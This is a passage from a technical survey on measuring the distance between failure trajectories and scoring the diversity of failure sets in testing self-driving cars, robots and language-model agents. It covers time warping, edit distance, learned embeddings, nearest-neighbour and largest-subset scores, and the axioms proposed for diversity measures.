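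*Review and Perspective for Distance Based Trajectory Clustering* (2015) states that the discrete Fréchet distance is not a metric. That is strictly correct, because a metric is zero only between identical runs, and the distance between P and Q is zero even though they differ. But the discrete Fréchet distance does satisfy the triangle inequality. If matched points in x and y are never more than 2 metres apart, and those in y and z never more than 3, then matching x to z through y keeps every pair within 5 metres.

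### When the delay is the fault

Time warping gives the better answer for P and Q if the extra step is surface variation, such as the simulator starting to log a moment earlier. But if the car in Q waited because the agent reacts slowly, the delay is the fault, and time warping's distance of 0 hides it. The positions alone don't show which of these happened.

A tester who knows how much delay is harmless can limit the warping. *Time Window Frechet and Metric-Based Edit Distance for Passively Collected Trajectories* (2022) describes the Sakoe-Chiba band, which allows step i to match step j only if i and j differ by at most w. With w = 0 and trajectories of equal length, the result is the lock-step sum. At ten steps a second, w = 3 permits shifts of up to 0.3 seconds, with no penalty for the shift itself.

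Penalizing the delay is more gradual. Suppose each matched pair adds an extra λ to the distance for every step between i and j. The distance between P and Q is then 5λ for small λ, while the distance between P and R stays at 1. With λ = 0.1, the delayed copy Q is closer to P than R is (0.5), and with λ = 0.3 it is farther away (1.5). The tester has to decide how many steps of delay are as serious as a metre of overshoot, which depends on the car and its surroundings.

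Changing the variable can have the same effect by accident, even if the formula stays the same. The speeds between successive steps are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 in P; 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 in Q; and 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 in R. Time warping has to match the first speeds with each other and the last speeds with each other, so the distance from P to Q is 2 and from P to R is 1. The delayed copy, Q, is now farther from P than R is.

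Some uses call for a distance that ignores pace. One baseline for detecting robot failures in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses soft dynamic time warping to measure how far a run is from the nearest expert demonstration. This method combines the total distances from all possible matchings instead of taking only the smallest. Tolerating delay helps here because a robot that completes the task slowly should not count as failing. It is riskier when every run has failed and the tester wants to know why.

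### Location, noise and frame rate

As with roads, map coordinates can make copies of the same failure look different. If the car in P repeats its run at a crosswalk 50 metres further on, the lock-step, Fréchet and Hausdorff distances are all 50 metres, and time warping gives 300 metres because it adds up the distances over six steps. Measuring positions relative to the crash, or to the other vehicle as Humeniuk and colleagues do, removes the shift. But it would also hide a fault tied to the place, such as a crosswalk whose faded markings the camera doesn't detect.

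A single bad sensor reading can outweigh a real difference. Suppose the log of P shows 0, 1, 9, 3, 4, 4. Compared with the correct log, the lock-step distance is 1.17, the time-warping distance is 7, and the Fréchet and Hausdorff distances are both 5. All four exceed the corresponding distances between P and R. The edit distance is only 1, the same as between P and R. The Fréchet and Hausdorff distances depend entirely on the worst point, which is why the 2015 clustering review warns that they can fail to compare trajectories as a whole.

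Published sources disagree about which distances are robust to noise. *TISIS* (2024) reports that LCSS is robust but time warping and EDR are not, while the 2023 survey calls LCSS noise-sensitive compared with Euclidean distance. The effect of noise on LCSS probably depends largely on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres, errors of 0.1 metres have little effect, but errors of about 0.5 metres can turn matches into mismatches throughout the run. In simulation, the tester can avoid most of this noise by logging the true state instead of the sensor readings.

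Small errors also accumulate in any distance that adds up steps. Two 400-step runs that differ by 0.05 metres at every step can be nearly 20 metres apart under time warping. Logging twice as often also increases the total. If the simulator records every position in P and R twice, their time-warping distance rises from 1 to 2, while the lock-step mean stays at 0.17. The "Euclidean mean" in Putze and colleagues falls by 29%, because it divides the square root of the summed squared differences by the number of values. Neither the time-warping distance nor the Euclidean mean is comparable between logs with different frame rates unless the tester resamples them first.

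### Rewarding a search for new trajectories

A trajectory distance can guide a search toward failures unlike those it has already found. Corso and colleagues added this to adaptive stress testing, a method that uses reinforcement learning, in 2019. At each step, the solver chooses disturbances, which in their study are the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors, and receives a penalty for unlikely ones. It also receives a large penalty if a run ends without a failure. The original reward gives every failure the same final value of 0, so it doesn't discourage the solver from repeating one.

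The modified reward pays for dissimilarity. When a run τ ends in failure, the solver receives

(γ/μ) · (D(τ, τ₁) + … + D(τ, τ_μ))

where D is the segment-averaged distance, τ₁ to τ_μ are failures it has already found, and γ sets how much novelty counts. The number μ is capped at the number of failures the tester has asked for.

In the experiment, two cars approached a crosswalk in a single lane, with a pedestrian on either side of the road. The first car started 20 metres away at 11.1 m/s and the second 37 metres away at 12.5 m/s. A failure occurred when the first car came within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian or of the second car. Both searches ran for the same number of iterations and returned 25 failures.

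| Type of failure | Original reward | With dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and car | 0 | 6 |

In all 25 failures from the original search, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped, which the car could not have prevented. The new reward also found cases where the first car braked too little or the second followed too closely. An engineer could fix those weaknesses, so the reward clearly helped in this comparison. However, the paper reports only one set of counts for each reward, so it is unclear how much they would vary between searches. Fifteen of the 25 failures found with the new reward were still unavoidable. A distance based on positions rewards the search when a pedestrian reaches the stopped car by a new path, even though the car behaves no differently.

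The same problem affects comparisons of finished test sets. *ROMAN* (2026) compares three scenario generators for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, by the time-warping distance between the paths of the other vehicles. The median distance was 74.05 for ROMAN's own generator, 62.19 for ABLE and 39.62 for LawBreaker. The surrounding traffic therefore moved in more varied ways in ROMAN's scenarios, but the distances don't include Apollo's own path. For several vehicles, LawBreaker's smallest distance was 0, which the paper attributes to many identical trajectories. Paths that differ only in how long a vehicle waits would also have a time-warping distance of 0.

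Two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions can look distinct in the raw numbers, so Humeniuk and colleagues use a coarser description to group failures after the search has ended. They label each step with an event and compare the resulting lists of events by edit distance. In their example, the list 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999 describes a car that cuts in (6) and then slows down (7) before the collision (999), with 0 for steps where nothing happens.

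Timing still affects this distance. If the other car slows down for two extra steps, the list is two edits away from the original. If it never cuts in, the list is only one edit away, because a 0 replaces the 6, so the crash with a different sequence of events counts as closer. Ten more uneventful steps at the start would add ten edits. The researchers tuned their clustering to match about 100 labelled scenarios, which may have reduced the effect of timing. Collapsing repeated labels before the comparison would remove it. Longer braking would then add no edits, and the missing cut-in would add two. However, a car that brakes for half a second and one that brakes for five seconds would get the same list.

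## Behaviour descriptors and learned embeddings

A list of event labels is already a compressed trajectory, and testers can compress much further to reduce computation. Comparing every pair of MDPFuzz crashes with time warping takes billions of table entries, but it would take only about 127,000 subtractions if three numbers described each run. Compression also gives long and short runs the same format and lets testers leave out variables unrelated to the failure. However, no distance can detect a difference that the compression has removed.

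A tester can describe each run with a set of hand-chosen features, called a behaviour descriptor, or train a model to turn each run into a vector, called an embedding.

### Descriptors chosen by hand

Mazouni and colleagues used a behaviour descriptor that records where and how fast a lunar lander first touched the ground. A program computes it by finding the first contact in the log and reading off the craft's horizontal position and speed. If one craft touches down 0.3 units to the right of the pad's centre and another 0.4 units to the left, both at a speed of 0.9, their descriptors are (0.3, 0.9) and (−0.4, 0.9), which are 0.7 apart. If the agent cut the engine too early in both runs, all of that 0.7 is surface variation. A craft that drifts off the edge of the map never touches the ground, so it has no descriptor, and the tester has to put such runs in a separate category.

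Other descriptors summarise the whole run. For a two-legged walking robot, the tester might take the average angle of the body. Here are two invented falls, with the angle in degrees at ten steps and forward as positive:

| Fall | Body angle | Average, whole run | Average, last two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 60 | 8 | 40 |
| Backward | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, −20, −60 | 8 | −40 |

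The whole-run averages are equal, so the distance between the two falls is zero, although one robot lands on its face and the other on its back. Adding the standard deviation (18° and 26°) separates them. But the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum don't depend on the order of the steps, so a robot that stumbles and recovers can get the same numbers as one that stumbles and falls.

Averages over a whole trajectory also depend on its length. If the first robot walks upright for another 90 steps before the same fall, its average drops from 8° to 0.8°, while the average over the last two steps stays at 40°.

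A descriptor can keep the order of events instead. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained simulated football teams to score in as many different ways as possible. They first measured variety by state entropy, which is high when the visited states are widely spread. A set of teams that used four distinct passing strategies had a lower entropy (0.0378) than a set that kept passing to the same player (0.0397), apparently because the players' positions varied more in the second set.

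They then switched to the passing route. Their program finds the player nearest the ball at each step, drops the steps where the ball is between players (–), and collapses repeats, so 4, 4, –, 7, 7, –, 4 becomes 4, 7, 4. Two teams count as playing the same way if their lists match. The route leaves out where on the pitch each pass happened, which is fine for counting passing strategies but would be a poor choice for studying a team that shoots from too far away.

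Fu and colleagues compared the joint torques of a simulated humanoid. They had left the torques out of the measure rewarded in training, so training could not raise the final score by varying them directly. Testers can likewise judge a search with a descriptor that the search did not optimise.

### Actions, visited states and distances between states

The football example is part of a wider argument about what a diversity measure should compare. Fu and colleagues compare whole policies instead of single failures, but the same problems arise with failures.

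Measures based on actions are easy to inflate. If a footballer far from the attack outputs random actions, an action-based measure will be high even though the attack never changes. The same could happen with the 25 crashes from Corso and colleagues' original search, in which the car had already stopped, because turning the steering wheel of a stationary car changes the recorded actions but not the crash.

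Fu and colleagues also give a grid-world example in which an agent has to get from the top left to the bottom right of a five-by-five grid. Two policies zigzag along the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. To a person, the two diagonal routes look alike and the edge route looks different.

| Measure | Two diagonal routes | Diagonal and edge route |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visited states where the actions differ | 0.50 | 0.13 |
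| Euclidean distance between actions | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Euclidean distance between positions | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance between positions | 5.7 | 11.3 |

(The earth mover's distance is the smallest total distance needed to move one set of positions onto the other.) Both action measures get the order wrong. The diagonal policies stay close together but choose different moves at four squares on each route. The diagonal and edge policies disagree only at the first square. After that they are mostly on different squares, where comparing their actions shows no difference.

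Comparing the distributions of visited states has another weakness. If two routes share no squares with the edge route, such a measure can rate both as equally different from it, even when one runs close beside it and the other far across the grid. Fu and colleagues therefore include the distance between states:

D(π₁, π₂) = E[g(d(s, s′))]

Here s and s′ are states that the two policies visit, d is the distance between them, g is a function that rescales d, and E is the average over pairs of states, matched in a chosen way. In practice, the comparison uses four consecutive states at a time, so that movement counts as well as position.

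Their experiments support leaving actions out of the distance measure, at least in large teams. Training four policies with a state-distance measure produced an average of 2.7 passing strategies from corner kicks. Adding the actions of all eleven players reduced the average to 1.0. On counter-attacks it fell from 3.3 to 2.3, and in a smaller game with three attackers it stayed at 3.0.

Dropping the actions can also hide differences between failures. On ice, a car that brakes and one that doesn't can slide along almost the same path into the same pedestrian, and only the recorded actions show that the faults differ. State distance also counts irrelevant variables, such as the position of a pedestrian far from the crash, though a trained measure can reduce this problem. When Fu and colleagues padded the states with random numbers in the three-attacker game, a version that learned its own comparison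 still found 3.0 strategies.

### How a model turns a run into a vector

The simplest learned compression is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of runs varies most and describes each run by its coordinates along the first few. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to simulated collisions of a commercial self-driving truck system. They clustered the coordinates and reversed the PCA to turn the clusters back into sequences of disturbances. Replaying these sequences made the truck fail again in the same scenarios and in similar ones. Few hand-chosen descriptors allow this check, but the check does not show whether the new collisions have the same fault as the old ones.

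An autoencoder is a neural network that can learn more complicated compressions:

1. The tester crops or resamples every run to the same size, for example 40 steps of 4 variables, or 160 numbers.
2. An encoder network turns the 160 numbers into a short vector, say of 8 numbers.
3. A decoder network turns the 8 numbers back into 160.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the original run and the rebuilt one.
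5. The tester discards the decoder and measures distances between the short vectors.

Step 4 determines what counts as similar, and it does not depend on faults. Suppose that the car brakes at 6 m/s² over the last five steps in half of the runs, and accelerates at 4 m/s² in the other half. Independently of this, half of the runs take place at a crosswalk 4 metres further along the map. If the vector can encode only one of these differences, the decoder's best output for the other is the midpoint. Leaving out the braking then adds 5² to the reconstruction error at each of five steps, or 125 in total. Leaving out the shift adds 2² at each of 40 steps, or 160. Training will therefore keep the shift, and L1 and S will get the same vector.

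In *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a variational (probabilistic) autoencoder on single states from human demonstrations of robot tasks. Its encoder assigns each state to one of several behaviour patterns, so a run becomes a list of pattern labels, similar to a list of events but with learned definitions instead of hand-written ones.

Training a model to predict actions gives a different notion of similarity. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues, 2025) gives every recorded run its own trainable vector z and trains a shared policy network to predict the run's action a from the state s and z, by minimising the average of −log π(a | s, z). L1 and S pass through the same states until the car brakes in L1 and accelerates in S, so the network can predict both actions only if the two vectors differ. This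 requires a log of the true state. If the log holds sensor readings instead, the network can predict the acceleration in S from the false reading, and one vector could serve both runs. Two runs from different starting points can also share a vector if the car responds to each state in the same way.

That is closer to what a tester wants, but this objective doesn't force similar runs to have nearby vectors. Petitbois and colleagues add a second version in which the policy also learns to predict the actions of similar runs when given one run's vector. They measure similarity by the Euclidean distance between state sequences, so the tester still has to choose a trajectory distance. Each vector is still trained only on its own run, and a new failure has no vector until the tester trains one. They accept this because an encoder for full trajectories is hard to train and can take too much compute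 for sequences of images.

Contrastive learning states directly which runs should count as alike. The tester takes a run and makes an altered copy, for instance by changing the lighting. Training then pulls the vectors of the two together and pushes other runs away. A common loss is

−log[e^(c₊/t) / (e^(c₊/t) + Σ e^(c₋/t))]

where c₊ is the cosine similarity between the run and its copy, each c₋ is the similarity to another run, and t controls how sharply the loss reacts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. With one other run and t = 0.5, similarities of 0.8 to the copy and 0.2 to the other run give a loss of 0.26. At 0.9 and −0.1 the loss is 0.13, so training moves the vectors that way.

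In a set of failures, however, many of the "other runs" may share a fault with the first. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into about two clusters, so much of the training of a contrastive model on them would go into separating near-copies. Using passing runs, or failures someone has labelled as different, as the "other runs" would reduce this problem.

### What pooling over time loses

Many encoders produce one vector per step or video frame, which the tester averages into one vector for the run. Suppose uneventful steps have the vector (1, 0) and one kind of mistake has (0, 1). A run of 400 steps with five such mistakes averages to (0.9875, 0.0125). A second run of the same length has five mistakes of the opposite kind, (0, −1), and averages to (0.9875, −0.0125). The cosine similarity between the two averages is 0.9997. If all five mistakes in each run fall in the last ten steps and the tester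 averages only those steps, the averages are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the similarity is 0.

Taking the largest value of each component instead of the average would keep brief mistakes visible, but a single odd frame could dominate the result. Like averaging, it would also lose the order of the steps.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependency-Aware Trajectory-Level Behavioural Metric for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to identify pivotal states and account for their different contributions to the trajectory. They also add a term to keep the representation varied, because training can otherwise collapse and give different runs nearly the same vector. They developed the method to help agents explore, and a state that matters for reward may not be where a fault shows.

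### Video and transcripts

Embedding rendered video lets a tester compare runs without access to the simulator's internal state. Fu and colleagues tried this with the humanoid by basing their diversity measure on camera images. The torque distance was 0.62 with images and 0.71 with the simulator's state. This difference is small relative to the standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.23, so images seem to have worked about as well in that case.

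Traffic scenes are harder because the important object can be tiny. In a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 0.1% of the image. Unless training rewards the encoder for representing pedestrians, the sky and the road surface can affect the vector far more than the pedestrian does.

Language-model agents, which work by writing text and running commands, leave transcripts instead of positions and speeds. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. A single vector for the whole transcript would have the same problem as the 400-step average.

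*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) embeds every step separately. It groups the steps with k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors around a chosen number of centres, and a language model names each group from a small sample. Each transcript then becomes a list of group labels, and the tester can compare these lists by edit distance. The method scales to millions of steps because no language model has to read them all. But Dar warns that long blocks of code in a step can obscure the distinctions that matter.

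*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) embeds only the text of the final answer in its example with an access-control agent. K-means put 58 answers in one group, 37 in another, and one in each of three more. The analysis treated those three as negligible, which may be fine for separating good runs from bad ones, but someone looking for rare faults should read them first. Comparing only final answers also groups two refusals together even if the agent reached them through different mistakes.

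### When objects and wording dominate

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) tested how well text embeddings sort failures by cause. Its main dataset has 100 simulated and 30 real videos of a robot failing at kitchen tasks. Experts had defined the causes and eight failure modes. A vision-language model wrote an explanation of each failure from selected frames. A second language model grouped the explanations into failure modes and assigned the failures to these modes.

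For the last step, Gupta and colleagues also tried using plain embeddings to assign each explanation to the group with the highest cosine similarity. This method's weighted F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong assignments, was 32.4%, compared with 85.5% for the language model. Both methods started from the same explanations, so the gap comes from how the text was compared.

BERTopic, a standard tool that clusters text embeddings, apparently sorted some failures by the objects in the scene. One group had the keywords "bread", "slice" and "toaster", and another had "remote", "laptop" and "television". The problem with this grouping is that a robot that drops a slice of bread would be grouped with one that toasts the wrong item, but not with one that drops a pot.

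Cosine similarity was also a poor measure of whether an explanation was right. On the real-robot videos, explanations from Cosmos-Reason1-7B had an average similarity of 0.69 to the experts' explanations, but a language-model judge accepted only 13% of them. Explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower average similarity, 0.63, but the judge accepted 57%. Sharing words such as "robot", "mug" and "sink" evidently raises the similarity a lot, even when the explanations give different causes.

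The better result calls for caution because the same model built the groups, assigned the failures to them, and acted as the judge in the evaluations. Also, if its judgments are right, 24% of the simulated failures and 43% of the real ones had a wrong explanation before any grouping began.

The strongest evidence that the groups reflect real weaknesses comes from a different robot, which navigates offices by camera. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples in places that matched its failure modes, such as blank walls and thin objects, and its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples collected uniformly reduced it only to 34%. This experiment resembles the one-fix test for ordinary software, but it treats all the groups at once, so it cannot show that each has a single fault.

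Length can also mislead. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 coding-agent transcripts. Longer runs are known to fail more often, but in their data this relationship reversed once they controlled for task difficulty. An embedding that reflects length may therefore sort failures by task.

### Remedies and their limits

With augmentation, the tester trains the encoder on altered copies of a failure, such as the same crash at noon and at dusk or the same transcript reworded, and rewards it for giving them the same vector. The tester has to know in advance which changes are irrelevant to the failure. If the car's camera misses pedestrians in low light, an encoder trained to disregard lighting will hide that fault.

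When the tester has recorded the nuisance factor, a cheaper method is to subtract its average. Suppose two kinds of crash have these vectors:

| Crash | Noon | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Late braking | (4, 2) | (−4, 2) |
| Following too closely | (4, 0) | (−4, 0) |

Late braking at noon is 8 away from late braking at dusk but only 2 away from close following at noon. The average is (4, 1) at noon and (−4, 1) at dusk. Subtracting these averages puts late braking at (0, 1) and close following at (0, −1) at both times of day, so lighting no longer affects the distances. But if every noon crash were late braking and every dusk crash a missed pedestrian, subtraction would put both faults at (0, 0) and make them indistinguishable. The method works only when each fault occurs under several lighting conditions.

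Embedding only the steps before the failure removes most of the uneventful material. Gupta and colleagues refine this by starting at the failure and moving outwards, keeping a frame only if it looks different enough from the last one kept. They measure the difference with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In simulation, the judge accepted 76% of the explanations based on these frames, compared with 66% to 69% for frames taken at fixed intervals.

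A language-model agent's mistake may come long before the visible failure. An agent that misreads a figure early on can take hundreds of sensible steps using the wrong number, and a window at the end of the run would miss the error. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a language model reads each failed run, marks the earliest clearly wrong step and describes the mistake. These descriptions are then grouped, with human review. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) similarly works from descriptions of failures, embedding them and sorting them into 16 groups with k-means. It bans generic words such as "verify" and "communicate" from the group names because they would fit almost any failure between cooperating agents.

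A short description solves the length problem, but it makes the distance depend on the model that wrote it. The model can also describe the same mistake differently each time, so *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) has a language model merge equivalent steps before comparing runs. If a model describes every late-braking crash, including S, as "failed to yield to a pedestrian", no embedding of those descriptions can distinguish S from the other crashes.

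## Averages, minima and nearest-neighbour scores for a set of failures

A set of n failures has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise distances. Each score below summarises these distances in one number, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between failures i and j.

| Score | Computation |
|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | add up dᵢⱼ over all pairs and divide by n(n − 1)/2 |
| Minimum distance | take the smallest dᵢⱼ |
| Mean distance to the k nearest neighbours | average each failure's k smallest distances, then average over all failures |
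| Minimum spanning tree length | connect all the failures with links between pairs, using the least total length |
| Largest subset more than t apart | count the failures in the largest subset where every dᵢⱼ > t |

Papers may use the same name for scores with different formulas. Su, Wegmann and colleagues found in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) that "remote-clique" means the sum of pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another.

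Suppose we describe each failure with one number between 0 and 1, such as the pedestrian's delay divided by its range. The distance between two failures is then the difference between their numbers.

| Score | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Minimum distance | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean to nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
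| Mean to 2 nearest neighbours | 0.5 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Spanning tree length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest subset more than 0.25 apart | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A tester would want the set 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 to score higher than 0, 0, 1, 1, which contains only two different failures and a copy of each. The set 0, 0.5, 1 should also score higher than 0, 1, because it adds a new failure. Only the largest-subset count ranks both pairs this way.

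### Mean pairwise distance

The mean is higher for the set with copies because a failure in the middle of the range is closer, on average, to the others than a failure at the end. The distances from 1/3 to the other three failures add up to 1.33. Moving that failure to 0, where it duplicates an existing one, raises the total to 1.67.

Mean distance can also favour clustered points over spread-out ones in two dimensions. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, compare two sets of 16 points in a square with sides of 1. The mean distance is 0.91, the highest possible, when four points are stacked on each corner, but 0.71 when the points are spread over the whole square. In an example from *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (2023), average similarity also failed to show that randomly scattered points were more diverse than clustered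 ones.

A new failure raises the mean pairwise distance only if its average distance to the existing failures is greater than the current mean. For example, adding a failure at 0.5 to failures at 0 and 1 lowers the mean from 1 to 0.67. The score can therefore fall during a search even when the search finds something new.

The mean is also a poor reward for a search, because it can score an exact repeat as highly as a new failure. The dissimilarity reward that Corso and colleagues added to adaptive stress testing depends on the average distance to earlier failures. If the earlier failures are at 0 and 1 on a line, a new failure at 0.5 and an exact repeat at 0 both have an average distance of 0.5.

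Even with better distances, the mean can barely change when the number of faults doubles. Suppose the tester knew the fault behind each failure, and set the distance between two failures to 0 if they share a fault and 1 if they don't. The mean would then be the share of pairs with different faults. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) scores the variety of ideas in generated programs this way, and shows that k equally common ideas give a score close to (k − 1)/k in a large sample. The same formula gives a mean of about 0.5 for two equally common faults, 0.90 for ten and 0.95 for twenty.

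Rare faults have even less effect. The mean is 0.51 when 100 failures are split evenly between two faults, but 0.02 when 99 come from one fault and one from the other. *Planning In Natural Language* counts this difference as an advantage over dividing the number of ideas by the number of samples, which gives 0.02 in both cases. The difference matters to someone who wants to know how often the next sample will repeat an old idea, but a tester looking for faults has found two in both cases. In the cxxfilt example, leaving out the bug that accounted for two of the 57,142 inputs would change the mean by less than 0.0001.

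Su and colleagues advise against using the mean at all, after comparing it with other scores on simulated data and text.

### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour distances are the basis of novelty search, a method that looks for new behaviour instead of high reward. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) defines the novelty of a candidate x as

ρ(x) = (1/k) · (d(x, v₁) + … + d(x, vₖ))

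where v₁ to vₖ are its nearest neighbours among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones. With failures at 0 and 1 in the archive and k = 1, a new failure at 0.5 has a novelty of 0.5 and a repeat at 0 has a novelty of 0. Mazouni and colleagues considered novelty search promising for testing agents because a run only passes or fails, which doesn't tell the search whether it is getting closer to a failure.

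Averaging the novelty of every failure gives a score for the set, but exact copies can distort it. If a simulator logs every failure twice, every nearest-neighbour distance is 0, however varied the failures are. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare eight well-spread pairs of identical points with a set of 15 identical points and one more point 0.1 away. The nearest-neighbour distances add up to 0 for the first set and 0.1 for the second, so the less varied set scores higher. The minimum distance is even more sensitive to copies, since a single duplicate anywhere in the set reduces it to 0.

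Increasing k makes the score less sensitive to single copies, but it brings back the problem with the mean. With k = 2, the set 0, 0, 1, 1 scores higher than the evenly spaced one, and with k = n − 1 the score is the mean pairwise distance. It is usually safer to remove exact copies before computing the score and keep k small.

Describing each failure with many numbers also causes a problem, because Euclidean distance and nearest-neighbour search become less meaningful in high-dimensional spaces (Salehi, 2021, *BR-NS*). If 100 parameters vary randomly between 0 and 1, two failures are typically about 4.1 apart, and most pairs are within 0.5 of that distance. A failure's nearest neighbour is then not much closer than any other failure, so which failure is nearest depends mostly on chance.

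### Spanning trees and largest subsets

On a line, the spanning tree length is the distance from the lowest failure to the highest, so adding failures between them doesn't change it. In a plane, adding a failure can shorten the tree. Three failures at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 have a tree of length 2. A fourth failure at the centre can be linked to each corner by a link of length 0.58, which shortens the tree to 1.73.

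*How Much Space Has Been Explored?* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the largest-subset count for collections of molecules, as #Circles. The researchers tested it on 10,000 compounds, 200 from each of 50 classes of biological activity. They checked how well each score tracked the number of classes present in random subsets of equal size. The largest-subset count and the sum of nearest-neighbour distances correlated notably better with that number than the other scores did. When compounds were added to the set one at a time, the largest-subset count did best.

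This is encouraging for testers because counting classes of molecules from distances resembles counting faults. However, every class had the same number of compounds, and molecules with similar structures often behave alike. Failures from one search are usually spread much less evenly across faults, and similar failures can come from different faults.

The count also depends heavily on t. For 11 failures spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 1, it is 11 at t = 0.05, 4 at t = 0.25 and 2 at t = 0.5. For six failures at 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.96, 0.98 and 1, it is 2 at all three thresholds. Trying several thresholds therefore helps the tester tell separate groups from gradual variation. One fault can still produce two groups, for example if pedestrians cross only from the left or the right.

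Finding the exact count is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. A simple alternative is to go through the failures in order and keep each one that is more than t from every failure already kept. Duplicate filters such as AutoFuzz's work in much the same way. The number kept depends on the order. With failures at 0, 0.5 and 1 and t = 0.6, starting at 0.5 keeps one failure, while starting at 0 keeps two.

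If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, this error is bounded. Every discarded failure is within t of a kept one, and two failures more than 2t apart can't both be within t of the same kept failure. The number kept is therefore at least the exact count for threshold 2t and at most the exact count for t. Dynamic time warping doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so these bounds may not hold for it.

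### Sets of different sizes

Searches rarely return the same number of failures, and most of these scores change with the size of the set even if its variety stays the same. Suppose that failures fall at random between 0 and 1. Their mean distance to the nearest neighbour is on average

(n + 2) / (2n(n + 1))

which is 0.055 for 10 failures and 0.005 for 100. The larger set covers the range better, yet scores less than a tenth as much. The minimum distance falls even faster, from 0.01 to 0.0001. The mean pairwise distance averages 1/3 for both sizes.

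Spanning trees have the opposite problem, because their length can grow with the number of failures even when the failures cover the same area. For failures in a grid filling a unit square, the tree has length 5 with 16 failures (four by four) and length 11 with 100 (ten by ten). Su and colleagues warn that scores that sum distances, including this one, are not comparable between sets of different sizes.

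No single correction for the number of failures works for every distance. Ten times as many random failures reduce the nearest-neighbour distance by about 90% on a line, but by only about 21% in ten dimensions. Failures usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so the tester doesn't know which correction to use.

A practical way to compare sets of different sizes is to draw random subsets of equal size and average their scores. To compare MDPFuzz's 291 crashes with the 157 from random testing, the tester would repeatedly draw 157 of the 291. But a subset can miss rare failures. If only two of the 291 crashes came from a particular fault, 21% of the subsets would contain neither.

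Another solution is to compare each set with a random sample of the same size. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) divides the number of clusters by the number of tests. This ratio usually approaches zero as tests accumulate, so the paper then divides it by the ratio for an equally large sample of random inputs. It classes a result of at least 0.98 as a negligible loss of diversity and one below 0.5 as a large loss. *t-METASET* (2022) similarly compares the mean pairwise distance between designs of artificial materials with the average over 30 random samples.

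When a set of failures is compared with a random sample, the sample should also contain only failures. The car may handle most random scenarios safely, so comparing crashes with them would confuse the variety among crashes with the difference between crashing and driving normally. Random testing may find too few failures for a large sample, and then only smaller subsets can be compared fairly.

### Three axioms

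To examine whether any score avoids all these problems, Mironov and Prokhorenkova stated three properties, or axioms, that a good score should have. They assume a fixed number of failures and a complete table of pairwise distances.

**Monotonicity** requires the score to rise if some distances grow and none shrink. Formally, if distance tables A and B have aᵢⱼ ≥ bᵢⱼ for every pair and aᵢⱼ > bᵢⱼ for at least one, then score(A) > score(B).

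**Uniqueness** requires that replacing a duplicate with a new element raises the score. If xₙ differs from all of x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ and x′ₙ is identical to one of them, then score(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, xₙ) > score(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x′ₙ).

**Continuity** requires that tiny changes in the distances do not make the score jump. If a sequence of distance tables A₁, A₂, … approaches A, then score(A₁), score(A₂), … must approach score(A).

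Without continuity, a score can meet the other two axioms and still rank sets badly. One such score ranks sets by their number of distinct points and breaks ties by mean distance. If the tester moved the 16 points stacked on the corners of the square very slightly apart, all 16 would be distinct, their mean distance would still be almost 0.91, and they would rank above the set that covers the whole square.

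None of the 14 kinds of score that Mironov and Prokhorenkova reviewed meets all three axioms. The mean is monotone and continuous but fails uniqueness. The minimum and the nearest-neighbour scores meet only continuity, and the largest-subset count meets none of the three. The Vendi score fails monotonicity because it can fall when a distance grows. The review does not include the spanning tree, which fails uniqueness because, in the triangle example, replacing a duplicate corner with the centre shortens the tree.

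Mironov and Prokhorenkova also built two scores that do meet all three axioms. MultiDimVolume looks at every subset of k failures, multiplies all the distances within it and keeps the largest product. It does this for each k from 2 to n and adds up the results:

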